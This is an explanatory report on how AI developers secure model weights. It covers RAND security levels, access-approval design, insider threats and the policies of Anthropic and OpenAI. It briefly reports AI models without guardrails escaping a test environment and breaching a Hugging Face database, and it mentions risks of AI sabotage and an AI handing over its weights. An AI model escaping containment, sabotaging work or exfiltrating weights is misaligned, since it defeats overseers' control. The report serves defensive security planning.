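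RAND identified 38 ways of attacking the weights, from simple deception of staff to a military takeover. One is to find and exploit an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at this, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since better software won't stop a thief who can walk into the data centre or bribe an engineer. A CISO whose authority covers only computer systems can't achieve SL3, because it also depends on guards, staff screening and suppliers. This is a practical reason to make one person responsible for the weights across all these areas.

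In 2024, RAND recommended that companies urgently centralise copies of the weights, use confidential computing, give fewer people access, make it harder to copy the weights through interfaces, have outsiders test their defences with attacks, use overlapping defences and set up programmes to catch insider threats. None of these measures was widely in place, though RAND thought companies could adopt all of them within a year. It offered its five security levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as a compliance regime.

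Two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the third level into something much closer to a checklist. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, against 31 attack methods that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, though one with thousands of researchers might take longer. Still, a CISO can now present the board with a defined project, and a board that refuses to fund it will find it harder to claim that nobody knew what to do.

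SL5 has also become more achievable. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible at the time, but by August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that a company could use proven technology to build an SL5 facility for running finished models. It would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It wouldn't suit researchers who change a model every day. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reduce this conflict by adapting to each use and hindering productivity as little as possible.

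The higher security levels require decisions that a CISO can't make alone. At SL4, RAND expects a company to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Only the CEO and the board can do that, and the investors whom the company must vet under SL4 may object. If the board adopts SL4 as a target but keeps the old release schedule, the CISO will be responsible for a level of security that the company isn't willing to delay releases to achieve.

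### Which controls need a named role

A company could carry out most of RAND's 2024 measures without deciding who is responsible for protecting the weights. The lists for SL3 to SL5 include a risk register, an insider threat programme and an experienced security team, but no individual owner. SL4 requires an empowered security team, and RAND leaves the company to choose the team's leader and that person's rank.

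NIST's catalogue, from which RAND adapted the SL3 controls, contains several that an organisation can't satisfy without giving someone a job:

- It must assign a senior official to authorise each system before the system starts operating.
- It must appoint a senior security officer with the resources to run a security programme.
- It must designate an official to manage each major security policy, such as the one on access.
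- It must assign account managers and document who oversees outside services.

FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, reproduces another of these controls. The authorising official or a representative has to approve the plan for testing a system's security before the tests begin. Without this approval, engineers who both run the storage and choose the tests might leave out an old backup server they know is insecure.

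NIST also has draft guidance on a system's security plan, which records the responsibilities of everyone who manages, supports or uses the system. For a cluster holding model weights, those people would include the researchers as well as the security staff.

The catalogue has more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements, and RAND selected from it. RAND's summary of SL3 gives the number of controls but not the roles that go with them. A developer that adopts the standard should check that it has an authorising official for the systems that hold its weights, and appoint one if it doesn't. This would take very little work compared with the other 200-odd controls, and it would give the company someone to ask when a control is late.

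RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security standards, and identified leadership as one of the foundations of a successful regime. This suggests that appointing a senior official is more than a formality. A control can require the appointment, but it can't ensure that the official has enough influence to be effective.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

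OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists model weights, training data and customer data among the critical assets that the company's security programme protects. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and inspects the buildings that house them. Access requires multi-factor authentication and the approval of more than one person. The company limits how much staff can request through an interface. It also screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity and runs models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections.

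These are sensible protections, and several match measures that RAND lists for SL3. But OpenAI doesn't claim a RAND level, so a reader can't tell which attackers the company expects to stop. OpenAI also limits access to "authorized personnel" and requires multi-party approval, but doesn't say who authorises the personnel or who the approving parties are.

The section on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. It doesn't name an individual security owner. The CISO appears only in a later section, which lists the people and groups who may propose changes to the framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for making such changes. These sections show that the CISO can propose better rules for protecting the weights,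 but not whether the CISO can refuse a risky transfer.

OpenAI may well have named an owner internally. It reports ISO 27001 certification, and if the certificate covers the systems that hold the weights, its auditors should have seen an asset inventory that names the weights' owner. A company might have a good reason to keep the name private. A person known to control the weights could become a target for bribery or blackmail, and RAND's SL5 measures include personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. But OpenAI already names its CISO in public, so if the CISO is responsible for the weights, saying so wouldn't tell an attacker much.

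In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include security for the weights. It first applied them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It says it can't commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone.

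ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard, is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Insiders are a central part of the threat that SL3 covers. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders the policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic described the amendment as minor, but it narrowed what the security team had to defend against in the same month that the company first applied the standard.

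Anthropic's more recent recommendations go further on insiders. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent misuse even by staff with the highest level of access, including the CEO. This is hard for any CISO who reports to the CEO, because the CISO would have to restrict the person who sets their pay. It would help if the CISO also reported to a board committee. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Somebody independent would need to read any results that concern a senior executive.

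Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Version 3.0, the one in METR's comparison, recommends security around SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and around SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These levels give outsiders a clearer target than OpenAI's list does. However, Google assigns oversight to internal governance bodies and doesn't name who is responsible for securing the weights either.

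### The security warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported in an investigation carried by The Indian Express that OpenAI staff had warned about the company's security for years. Five people familiar with the matter said some employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

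Many of the complaints were about how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified for their own work.

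In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into internal systems, including the main code repository.

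In a more unusual case, the Justice Department announced on 13 October that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge has not been proven, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters.

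OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. Its spokesperson said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, restricts access to sensitive work and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories. It also said the main repository doesn't contain the model weights.

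That last point limits what the case can show. The employees complained about code, research documents and internal tools, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of planting a recorder in a conference room. The report doesn't indicate that anyone copied OpenAI's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says the main defence for this kind of technical know-how is to give each employee only the parts they need. A company can fail badly at that and still keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers. Stolen code could help a thief work out how those servers operate, but OpenAI's weights may still have been much safer than its documents.

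The case is more informative about who is responsible for security. Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's CISO since October 2024, and the company says he leads its security approach. But Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing its internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

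This can be read favourably, because Sottiaux could move engineers whom Stuckey may not have controlled, and a product executive who accepts a delay to his own projects can probably get more done than a CISO who has to ask for one. NIST gives authorising officials a similar combination of budget and responsibility. A less favourable reading is that the company's security depended on an executive whose main job is to ship products, and who could move the engineers back when the next launch fell behind schedule. Reuters doesn't report how the two men divide the work or which of them would answer for a theft.

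Employees had taken their warnings to top leaders and directors, so the company almost certainly had some information about the problem. But there is no sign in the public record that anyone formally accepted the risk of leaving so much code and research open to so many staff. NIST's procedure would have required a senior official to sign for that decision. That official would not have been Stuckey, who arrived about two years after the earliest warnings. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Sottiaux may be the right person to lead it, but the company will also need someone to maintain the controls after the engineers return to their usual work.

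## How does someone inside a company get access to the weights, and who can refuse?

Much of a security owner's work involves individual requests, such as a researcher asking to read or copy the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both require more than one person's approval, so any approver can refuse. In their published descriptions, neither company identifies the approvers or explains what happens when a senior researcher disputes a refusal.

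### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher who studies models' inner workings to find out why they behave as they do wants to spend a day working on the latest checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues list this research among the kinds of work that need direct access to the weights, along with training, fine-tuning and running the model.

A researcher who wants access first states which checkpoint she needs, on which machines, for how long and why. The asset owner, or a deputy who knows the model, decides whether the experiment is worth the risk and whether she could do it through an interface that doesn't let her copy anything. "Research" is too vague a reason for the owner to judge, but it would be enough to list the measurements she plans and explain why the interface can't provide them.

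The owner also has to be confident that the person making the request is who she claims to be. Anthropic makes anyone seeking access to weights sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough. This wouldn't stop an impostor hired by the company, because the impostor would have a genuine key. Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs in the United States using stolen identities and AI-generated images. They think the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against such threats.

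If the owner approves, the request goes to a second person, preferably in the security team and outside the researcher's reporting line. This person checks where the weights will go and who else can use those machines, and can refuse even if the science is excellent. Anthropic requires the second person's authorisation at the time of the request, so an earlier general approval wouldn't count. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by requiring at least one of the two approvers to be a weight custodian, a member of the company's most closely vetted group.

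Access then opens for the agreed day and closes automatically. While it is open, the system logs which files she reads and any transfers she starts. If she needs another day, she has to ask again.

Every few months, the asset owner should review the list of people who may request access and remove those who no longer need to. When the researcher moves to another team, her right to ask should end the same day. RAND includes role-based access among its controls for model weights. This ties permissions to a person's job, so they can change when the job does, provided someone updates the personnel records.

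A company can easily miss a researcher's move to a less sensitive job, because nobody needs to vet her for it and her old permission does no visible harm. Thiergart and colleagues recommend screening people again when they move to a more sensitive job, and otherwise every 13 to 18 months. Contractors are harder to track because their own employer is the first to know when they change jobs. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 began with a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, calls the incident perhaps the most significant of Anthropic's recent lapses.

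### What the controls leave for people to settle

The table sets out each step, with the person who should make the decision.

| Step | Decision | Who should decide | Technical control | What the control cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Does this task need the weights themselves? | Asset owner or deputy | Sign-in with a physical key; a form that rejects blank fields | Whether the stated reason is true |
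| Owner's approval | Is the work worth the risk? | Asset owner or deputy | A gate that stays shut without approval | Who may grant an exception |
| Second approval | Are the destination and conditions safe? | A member of the security team outside the requester's reporting line | A key split between two people, or software that requires two approvals | Who holds the encryption keys, and whether the second approver read the request |
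| Time limit | How long does the task need? | Both approvers, up to a maximum set by the security owner | Automatic expiry | Who may raise the maximum |
| Logging | What counts as suspicious, and what happens next? | Head of security monitoring | Logs that users can't edit; automatic alerts | Who reads the logs, and who acts on an alert |
| Periodic review | Does each person still need the right to ask? | Asset owner, with checks by internal audit | Suspension of every name that the owner doesn't reconfirm | Whether the owner will remove a colleague |
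| Change of job | When does the right to ask end? | Security owner, on notice from the person's manager | A link between personnel records and permissions | Whether the manager reports the move on time |

The encryption keys matter most, because an infrastructure engineer who holds a complete key and can reach the files can read the weights whatever the approvers decide. Thiergart and colleagues give two ways to enforce a two-person rule. Software can check for two approvals before it releases the key, which is convenient, but an administrator who can alter the software can remove the check. Alternatively, the company can split the key between two people so that neither can decrypt anything alone. This is more secure but less convenient, especially when one of them is unavailable.

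The engineer on duty should have the authority to suspend anyone's access as soon as an alert comes in and explain afterwards. Suppose the monitoring system detects a large transfer from the head of research's account at two in the morning. If the engineer has to find the CISO before suspending the account, the weights may be stolen in the meantime. The head of research would lose at most a few hours' work to a mistaken suspension.

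Some warning signs don't appear in computer logs. According to NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, people who commit certain insider crimes have often quarrelled with coworkers or shown lasting resentment beforehand. Personnel files might therefore help investigators, but opening them raises privacy concerns, so NIST recommends involving lawyers. The company should decide in advance who may open a researcher's file and on what grounds.

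### What a time limit achieves

Suppose 120 people have standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. On any day, any of them, or a thief using one of their accounts, could reach the weights. If each person needs the weights only two days a month, and access closes at the end of each of those days, the average number of accounts that could reach the weights on a given day falls to about eight (120 × 24 ÷ 365), a reduction of about 93 per cent.

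Cutting the number of people while keeping standing access reduces exposure less than limiting each person's days. Thirty people with standing access have 10,950 person-days of access a year, nearly four times as many as 120 people with two days a month each. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, but a company could reduce exposure more without removing anyone. If it did both, thirty people with two days a month each would have only 720 person-days.

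Person-days measure the opportunity for theft, and reducing them may not reduce the risk in proportion. A thief who has taken over an account might wait for its next approved day, and a dishonest employee can request one. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. Time limits work best when a thief is in a hurry or when old permissions have been forgotten.

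Limiting how fast data can leave the secure machines makes it harder for an insider to steal the weights a little at a time. For example, at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take about eleven and a half days to copy out. An insider who could copy for only two days a month would need almost six months, and the monitoring team would have to miss the traffic every time. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 but called them preliminary. It expected them to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights without detection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker has defeated every other defense.

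### Two approvers who make the same mistake

A second approver adds much less protection if they tend to follow the first. Suppose one approver wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad requests. If a second has the same error rate but judges independently, the two together approve only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of bad requests.

Now suppose the second approver copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. Once the first has passed a bad request, the second passes it with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525. Together they pass 0.05 × 0.525, or about 2.6 per cent, of bad requests, which is about 26 in every 1,000 instead of two or three.

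Even if the second approver copied the first a tenth of the time, the failure rate would almost triple, to about 0.7 per cent. Adding a third approver wouldn't make up for frequent copying. If the second and third each copied the first approver half the time, the three together would still pass about 1.4 per cent of bad requests, more than five times as many as two independent approvers. A company that is worried about its approvals should therefore make the second approver more independent before adding a third.

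The 5 per cent figure is invented, but approvers do have reasons to copy each other. A junior security engineer may hesitate to refuse a request that the head of research has already approved. Even if neither approver defers to the other, both can make the same mistake because they rely on the requester's summary of the experiment.

Several changes would help:

- The system can hide the first decision until the second approver has made theirs.
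- It can choose the second approver itself, so that the researcher can't pick a friend.
- The two approvers can report to different executives, so that no single boss can press both of them.
- The company can rotate the duty among several people, as NIST suggests to reduce the risk of collusion.

A company could also test how well its approvers catch bad requests together. The security team would occasionally submit fake ones, such as a request for a checkpoint unrelated to the stated experiment, and count how many are approved. If two approvers each approve 5 per cent of the fake requests and judge independently, both should approve the same request about 0.25 per cent of the time. If both approve 3 per cent, they aren't judging independently.

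### Exceptions, emergencies and administrators

Any access procedure needs exceptions. For example, a training run may have to read and write checkpoints for weeks and can't stop each day for approval. The security owner should decide on each exception together with someone from outside the team that wants it, and set an end date so that it doesn't become standing access. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that it still had exceptions and bypasses to its controls to resolve, and that it needed better figures on whether staff were resolving them on time.

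If the security approver refuses access and the head of research insists on it, the dispute should go to an executive senior to both, probably the CEO. An executive who overrules the refusal should accept the risk in writing and give reasons. The security approver can then refuse without having to win every argument, because the executive has to take responsibility for overruling them.

A two-person rule can fail in an emergency when only one person is available. Suppose the main storage cluster begins to fail overnight and the only engineer awake has to move the checkpoints or lose them. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Losing a checkpoint might cost a lot of money but would rarely endanger the public, so a company shouldn't use this advice to justify a general emergency bypass.

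A sensible arrangement would let the engineer open a sealed emergency account that alerts the security owner at once and expires within hours. The next day, someone who didn't use the account would review why it was opened and check what happened to any copies. If the same team opens the emergency account every week, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow or the team is using the account to avoid it. Closing access should never need a second person, even in an emergency.

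Administrators who can edit the access rules have the most power in this system, though they may never request the weights themselves. One of them could add a friend to the list of approvers, extend a time limit to a year or turn off logging. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes two standard remedies. The company requires at least two administrators to cooperate on any security-critical task, and it divides duties so that no one person or team can make a change with broad effects alone. Logs should go to a system that these administrators can't edit.

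Anthropic applies a version of this to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. It requires additional reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to own the most critical parts. It also uses its Claude model to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the review may not be an independent check, so a person should still review any change to the access rules.

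### Versions without safeguards

Staff can do serious harm with a model without copying its weights. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public model. An interface can stop them from taking the weights, but a dishonest employee could still ask the model for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns of both theft and misuse by employees and contractors with privileged access.

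A company should treat permission to query an unrestricted version of a model as separate from permission to handle its weights. An engineer who maintains the storage may need to handle encrypted weights but have no reason to query the model, while a biosecurity tester may only need to query it. The asset owner can judge whether an experiment needs a checkpoint, but someone who understands the particular danger, such as the head of biosecurity testing, is better placed to decide who may ask an unrestricted model about viruses.

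Anyone who can both read a model's weights and train them further can remove its refusals and produce an unrestricted version. An approver who grants both abilities therefore also grants access to a model without safeguards, and should assess the request on that basis.

Monitoring matters more for these versions because the usual filters are off. Somebody outside the testing team should read a sample of the conversations, since colleagues may find it awkward to report each other. When trusted customers receive a version with reduced safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 deployment standard suggests vetting the users, controlling and monitoring their access, keeping logs and planning for incidents. The same conditions would suit Anthropic's own staff.

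Approval should also state which networks and tools the model itself may use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The staff running the test may have had every permission they needed. An approver who considers only whether the people are trustworthy would miss this danger.

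The same applies to AI agents that work on a researcher's behalf. An agent that uses her account while she has access to the weights can read everything she can. Transformer describes a worse case, in which a malicious insider directs a well-behaved AI to hand over its own weights to a foreign government. The simplest rule is that approval for a person doesn't extend to her agents unless the approvers say so.

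### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has published the more detailed description. Besides the physical key and the second authorisation, its system requires a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically. When it announced these measures, Anthropic said two-party authorisation followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

Anthropic calls the second authorisation "peer review" but doesn't explain how the system chooses the peer. If the second person can be a colleague on the same project, the two judgements may not be independent. Its description of the system also omits the number of people who can request or approve access, the typical length of a permission and the share of requests refused.

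In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. It defined them as people who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request time-limited access to those systems. The two-party system restrains these insiders to some extent, but Anthropic didn't claim to stop them. The mention of persistent access suggests that some employees may have had it, though Anthropic doesn't say whether any did.

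OpenAI requires multi-party approval for unreleased weights and adds detailed logging. It promises regular review of access controls in its entry on interface access, but not in its entry on the weights. It also says it "may" monitor and log the granting of interface access, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people have access, how often it reviews the controls, or how many exceptions are in force, so a reader can't tell whether its arrangement is closer to 43,800 person-days a year or to 2,880. Publishing the number of people with access would reveal little to an attacker, who needs names, and neither company would have to publish those.

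### The cost to researchers

Researchers reasonably object that these restrictions slow their work. Someone who is used to changing a line of code and rerunning the experiment a minute later will find waiting for two signatures frustrating. The objection is strongest at the highest security levels. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit interactive coding on the isolated machines that hold the weights, so the company would have to test and sign every program before a researcher could run it there. They also concede that their limits on moving data between sites might make it infeasible to spread a training run across several data centres.

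Approvals alone take much less time. In the example with 120 people, researchers would make 2,880 one-day requests a year, or about 11 per working day. If two approvers each spent ten minutes on every request, they would need 960 hours in total, about half of one person's working year. But if every request took four hours to approve and the researcher could do nothing useful in the meantime, the company would lose 11,520 hours, or more than six working years. Paying for extra approvers to answer each request within half an hour would be well worth it. Researchers could also request access for planned experiments the day before.

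Requiring two approvers also means that more good requests are refused. If each approver independently refuses 5 per cent of good requests, at least one will refuse 9.75 per cent of them. That would mean about 280 wrong refusals a year, compared with 144 with a single approver. Independence between approvers helps stop bad requests, but it also increases wrong refusals. Approvers should give their reasons so that the researcher can correct a misunderstanding and ask again the same day.

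The best reply to the objection is that most researchers can work through an interface without approval for each session, so the procedure applies only to the few who need the weights themselves. RAND also argues that securing weights hurts productivity less than securing algorithmic insights, because protecting insights requires broader restrictions on daily work. Needing approval to copy a file disrupts a researcher's work less than being unable to talk freely with colleagues.

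An interface isn't enough for researchers who study a model's inner workings. They need the weights more than most staff do, and some of them are trying to find out whether the model is safe. If a company made their access slow while its product teams worked freely through an interface, it would delay research that could make its models safer. It could instead give these researchers priority in the queue for access, or build them a permanent workspace on the secured machines with a limit on what can leave.

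A slow procedure can also make the weights less secure. Researchers who expect to wait two days for approval may keep an unofficial copy from their last session, and the security team can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. The security owner should therefore track waiting times as closely as suspicious transfers. If delays grow, adding approvers is safer than granting more standing access.

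## What happens when a model is ready but its protection is not?

A company can finish training a model before it has secured the machines that hold it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a rule that once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must protect the model's weights to a stated standard before releasing it and, in some cases, before training it further. At both companies, the executives who approve releases also judge whether the protection is good enough, and each company has left itself ways to relax the rule. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, and in February 2026 it made its promise to pause depend largely on what its rivals do.

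### How a threshold holds up a model

Under the policy that Anthropic had in force until February 2026, staff had to show that a new model was well short of each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed it. Testers also had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they tested versions without the usual refusals.

Anthropic required two kinds of protection for a model that crossed the first threshold for biological or chemical weapons. The ASL-3 deployment standard covers misuse by users, and the ASL-3 security standard covers theft of the weights. The company could continue training with only the security standard in place. This makes sense because the weights can be stolen before release, when customers can't yet use the model.

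If the security wasn't ready, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could approve a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If no substitute was adequate, Anthropic promised to delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need deletion rarely, and it is hard to picture a company erasing its best model. The threat was still useful because a security chief could cite it when asking for money a year in advance.

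OpenAI also requires security controls against theft while a model at its High threshold is still in development, but it doesn't require filters against misuse until external release. For AI that speeds up AI research, security controls are the only safeguard that OpenAI's guidelines specify at High. If a model reaches Critical in any area, the guidelines require OpenAI to halt development until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

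### Who can declare the protection ready?

The table compares the two versions of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Decision | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses; leadership has the final decision |
| Is the protection good enough? | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO | The SAG assesses; leadership has the final decision |
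| Can the company go ahead with less? | CEO and RSO for an equivalent substitute; the board for a change to the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | No separate approver named |

In 2025 Anthropic's staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company met the standard. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decided whether it did, and had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. The chief information security officer had no formal part in that decision, although the security team presumably supplied most of the evidence. Anthropic also had to plan for independent tests by experienced attackers, who could report weaknesses to management but couldn't withhold approval.

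The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. This left the two executives a lot of room for judgement, because competent experts could disagree about whether a company is highly protected. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, a figure that anyone with a staff list can check.

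### The insider footnote of May 2025

Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Both the March and May versions of the policy list "internal employees" among the attackers covered, but a footnote limits that coverage. Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" in the March version but only "basic insider risk" in the May version.

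| Insider | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights, and can't request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has access or can request it, and isn't working for a state | Apparently covered | Excluded |
| Is working for a state | Unclear unless "highly sophisticated", in which case excluded | Excluded |

The change mattered most for employees with access to the weights who act for themselves or for a criminal group that has bribed them. For people working for a state, the change was smaller than it looks, because the main text of the March version already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising insiders. The old footnote fit poorly with that exclusion.

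The amendment excluded the employees who could most easily steal the weights, because Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. A junior researcher who can request a day with the weights counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic risk.

The obvious criticism is about the timing. Until the amendment, the CEO and the RSO would have had to find that Anthropic was well protected against most of these people too. If Anthropic couldn't have met that standard, the rule would have delayed the model or forced the company to find a substitute, as intended, and the company changed the rule instead. If it could have met the standard, it is harder to see why the change was urgent. Anthropic's published explanation doesn't establish whether it could have.

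That explanation is about the kind of harm the standard was meant to prevent. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses those safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, it expected the main danger to be an AI system sabotaging the company's work from within.

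The argument about weapons is reasonable if an employee steals the file and keeps it, but much weaker if the employee publishes it, because a single leak could give everyone a model whose safeguards they can remove. The argument about AI research implies that theft hardly matters to that danger, but then it is unclear why Anthropic required the ASL-3 security standard for such models.

Still, Anthropic made the change openly. Its policy required the board to approve amendments in consultation with the Trust, and the company published the new wording with its reasons. Keeping the old promise and certifying that the company met it when it didn't would have been worse. The amendment removed the need to show, before a release, that the controls on employees with access were strong enough, but it left the controls themselves in place, such as the second person's authorisation for each request.

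Anthropic later said that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, and counted this among the policy's successes. This is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to improve its security, but weaker evidence that a company will accept a delay, because Anthropic met an easier standard than the one it had set two months earlier.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

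Anthropic's old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest security requirements are now among the industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet its higher standards alone. It also cited RAND's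 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible, but that reason is weaker now that RAND has become more optimistic.

The company said it could have defined its future security levels to be easy to meet, but that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point, and a critic could make the same point about the insider footnote.

The latest version found, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

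- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

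If a competitor adopts one clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly linked to automation. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for a model that helps novices make biological weapons, but such a model doesn't trigger either promise to delay unless it also meets this definition. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its executives.

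Anthropic has also revised the definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold for faster progress would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. There is a sensible argument for this, since the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But the definition determines when the promise to delay applies, and the CEO and the RSO propose changes to the definition, which the board must approve.

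Under its old policy, Anthropic expected models that dramatically accelerated AI research to need at least protection against theft by states. It now recommends that the industry protect such models at roughly RAND's SL4, while its own plan is to do ambitious security research, improve monitoring and report publicly on its progress. It no longer promises to delete weights it can't protect.

One change makes the rule stricter. The CEO and the RSO still approve the company's Risk Reports and normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This allows someone without a financial stake in the company to refuse, though the safeguard depends largely on the executives admitting that the argument about rivals played a major part.

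### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI had to apply its own rule in August 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

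The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary protection, work it had left for later. A forum commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the company for not working out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

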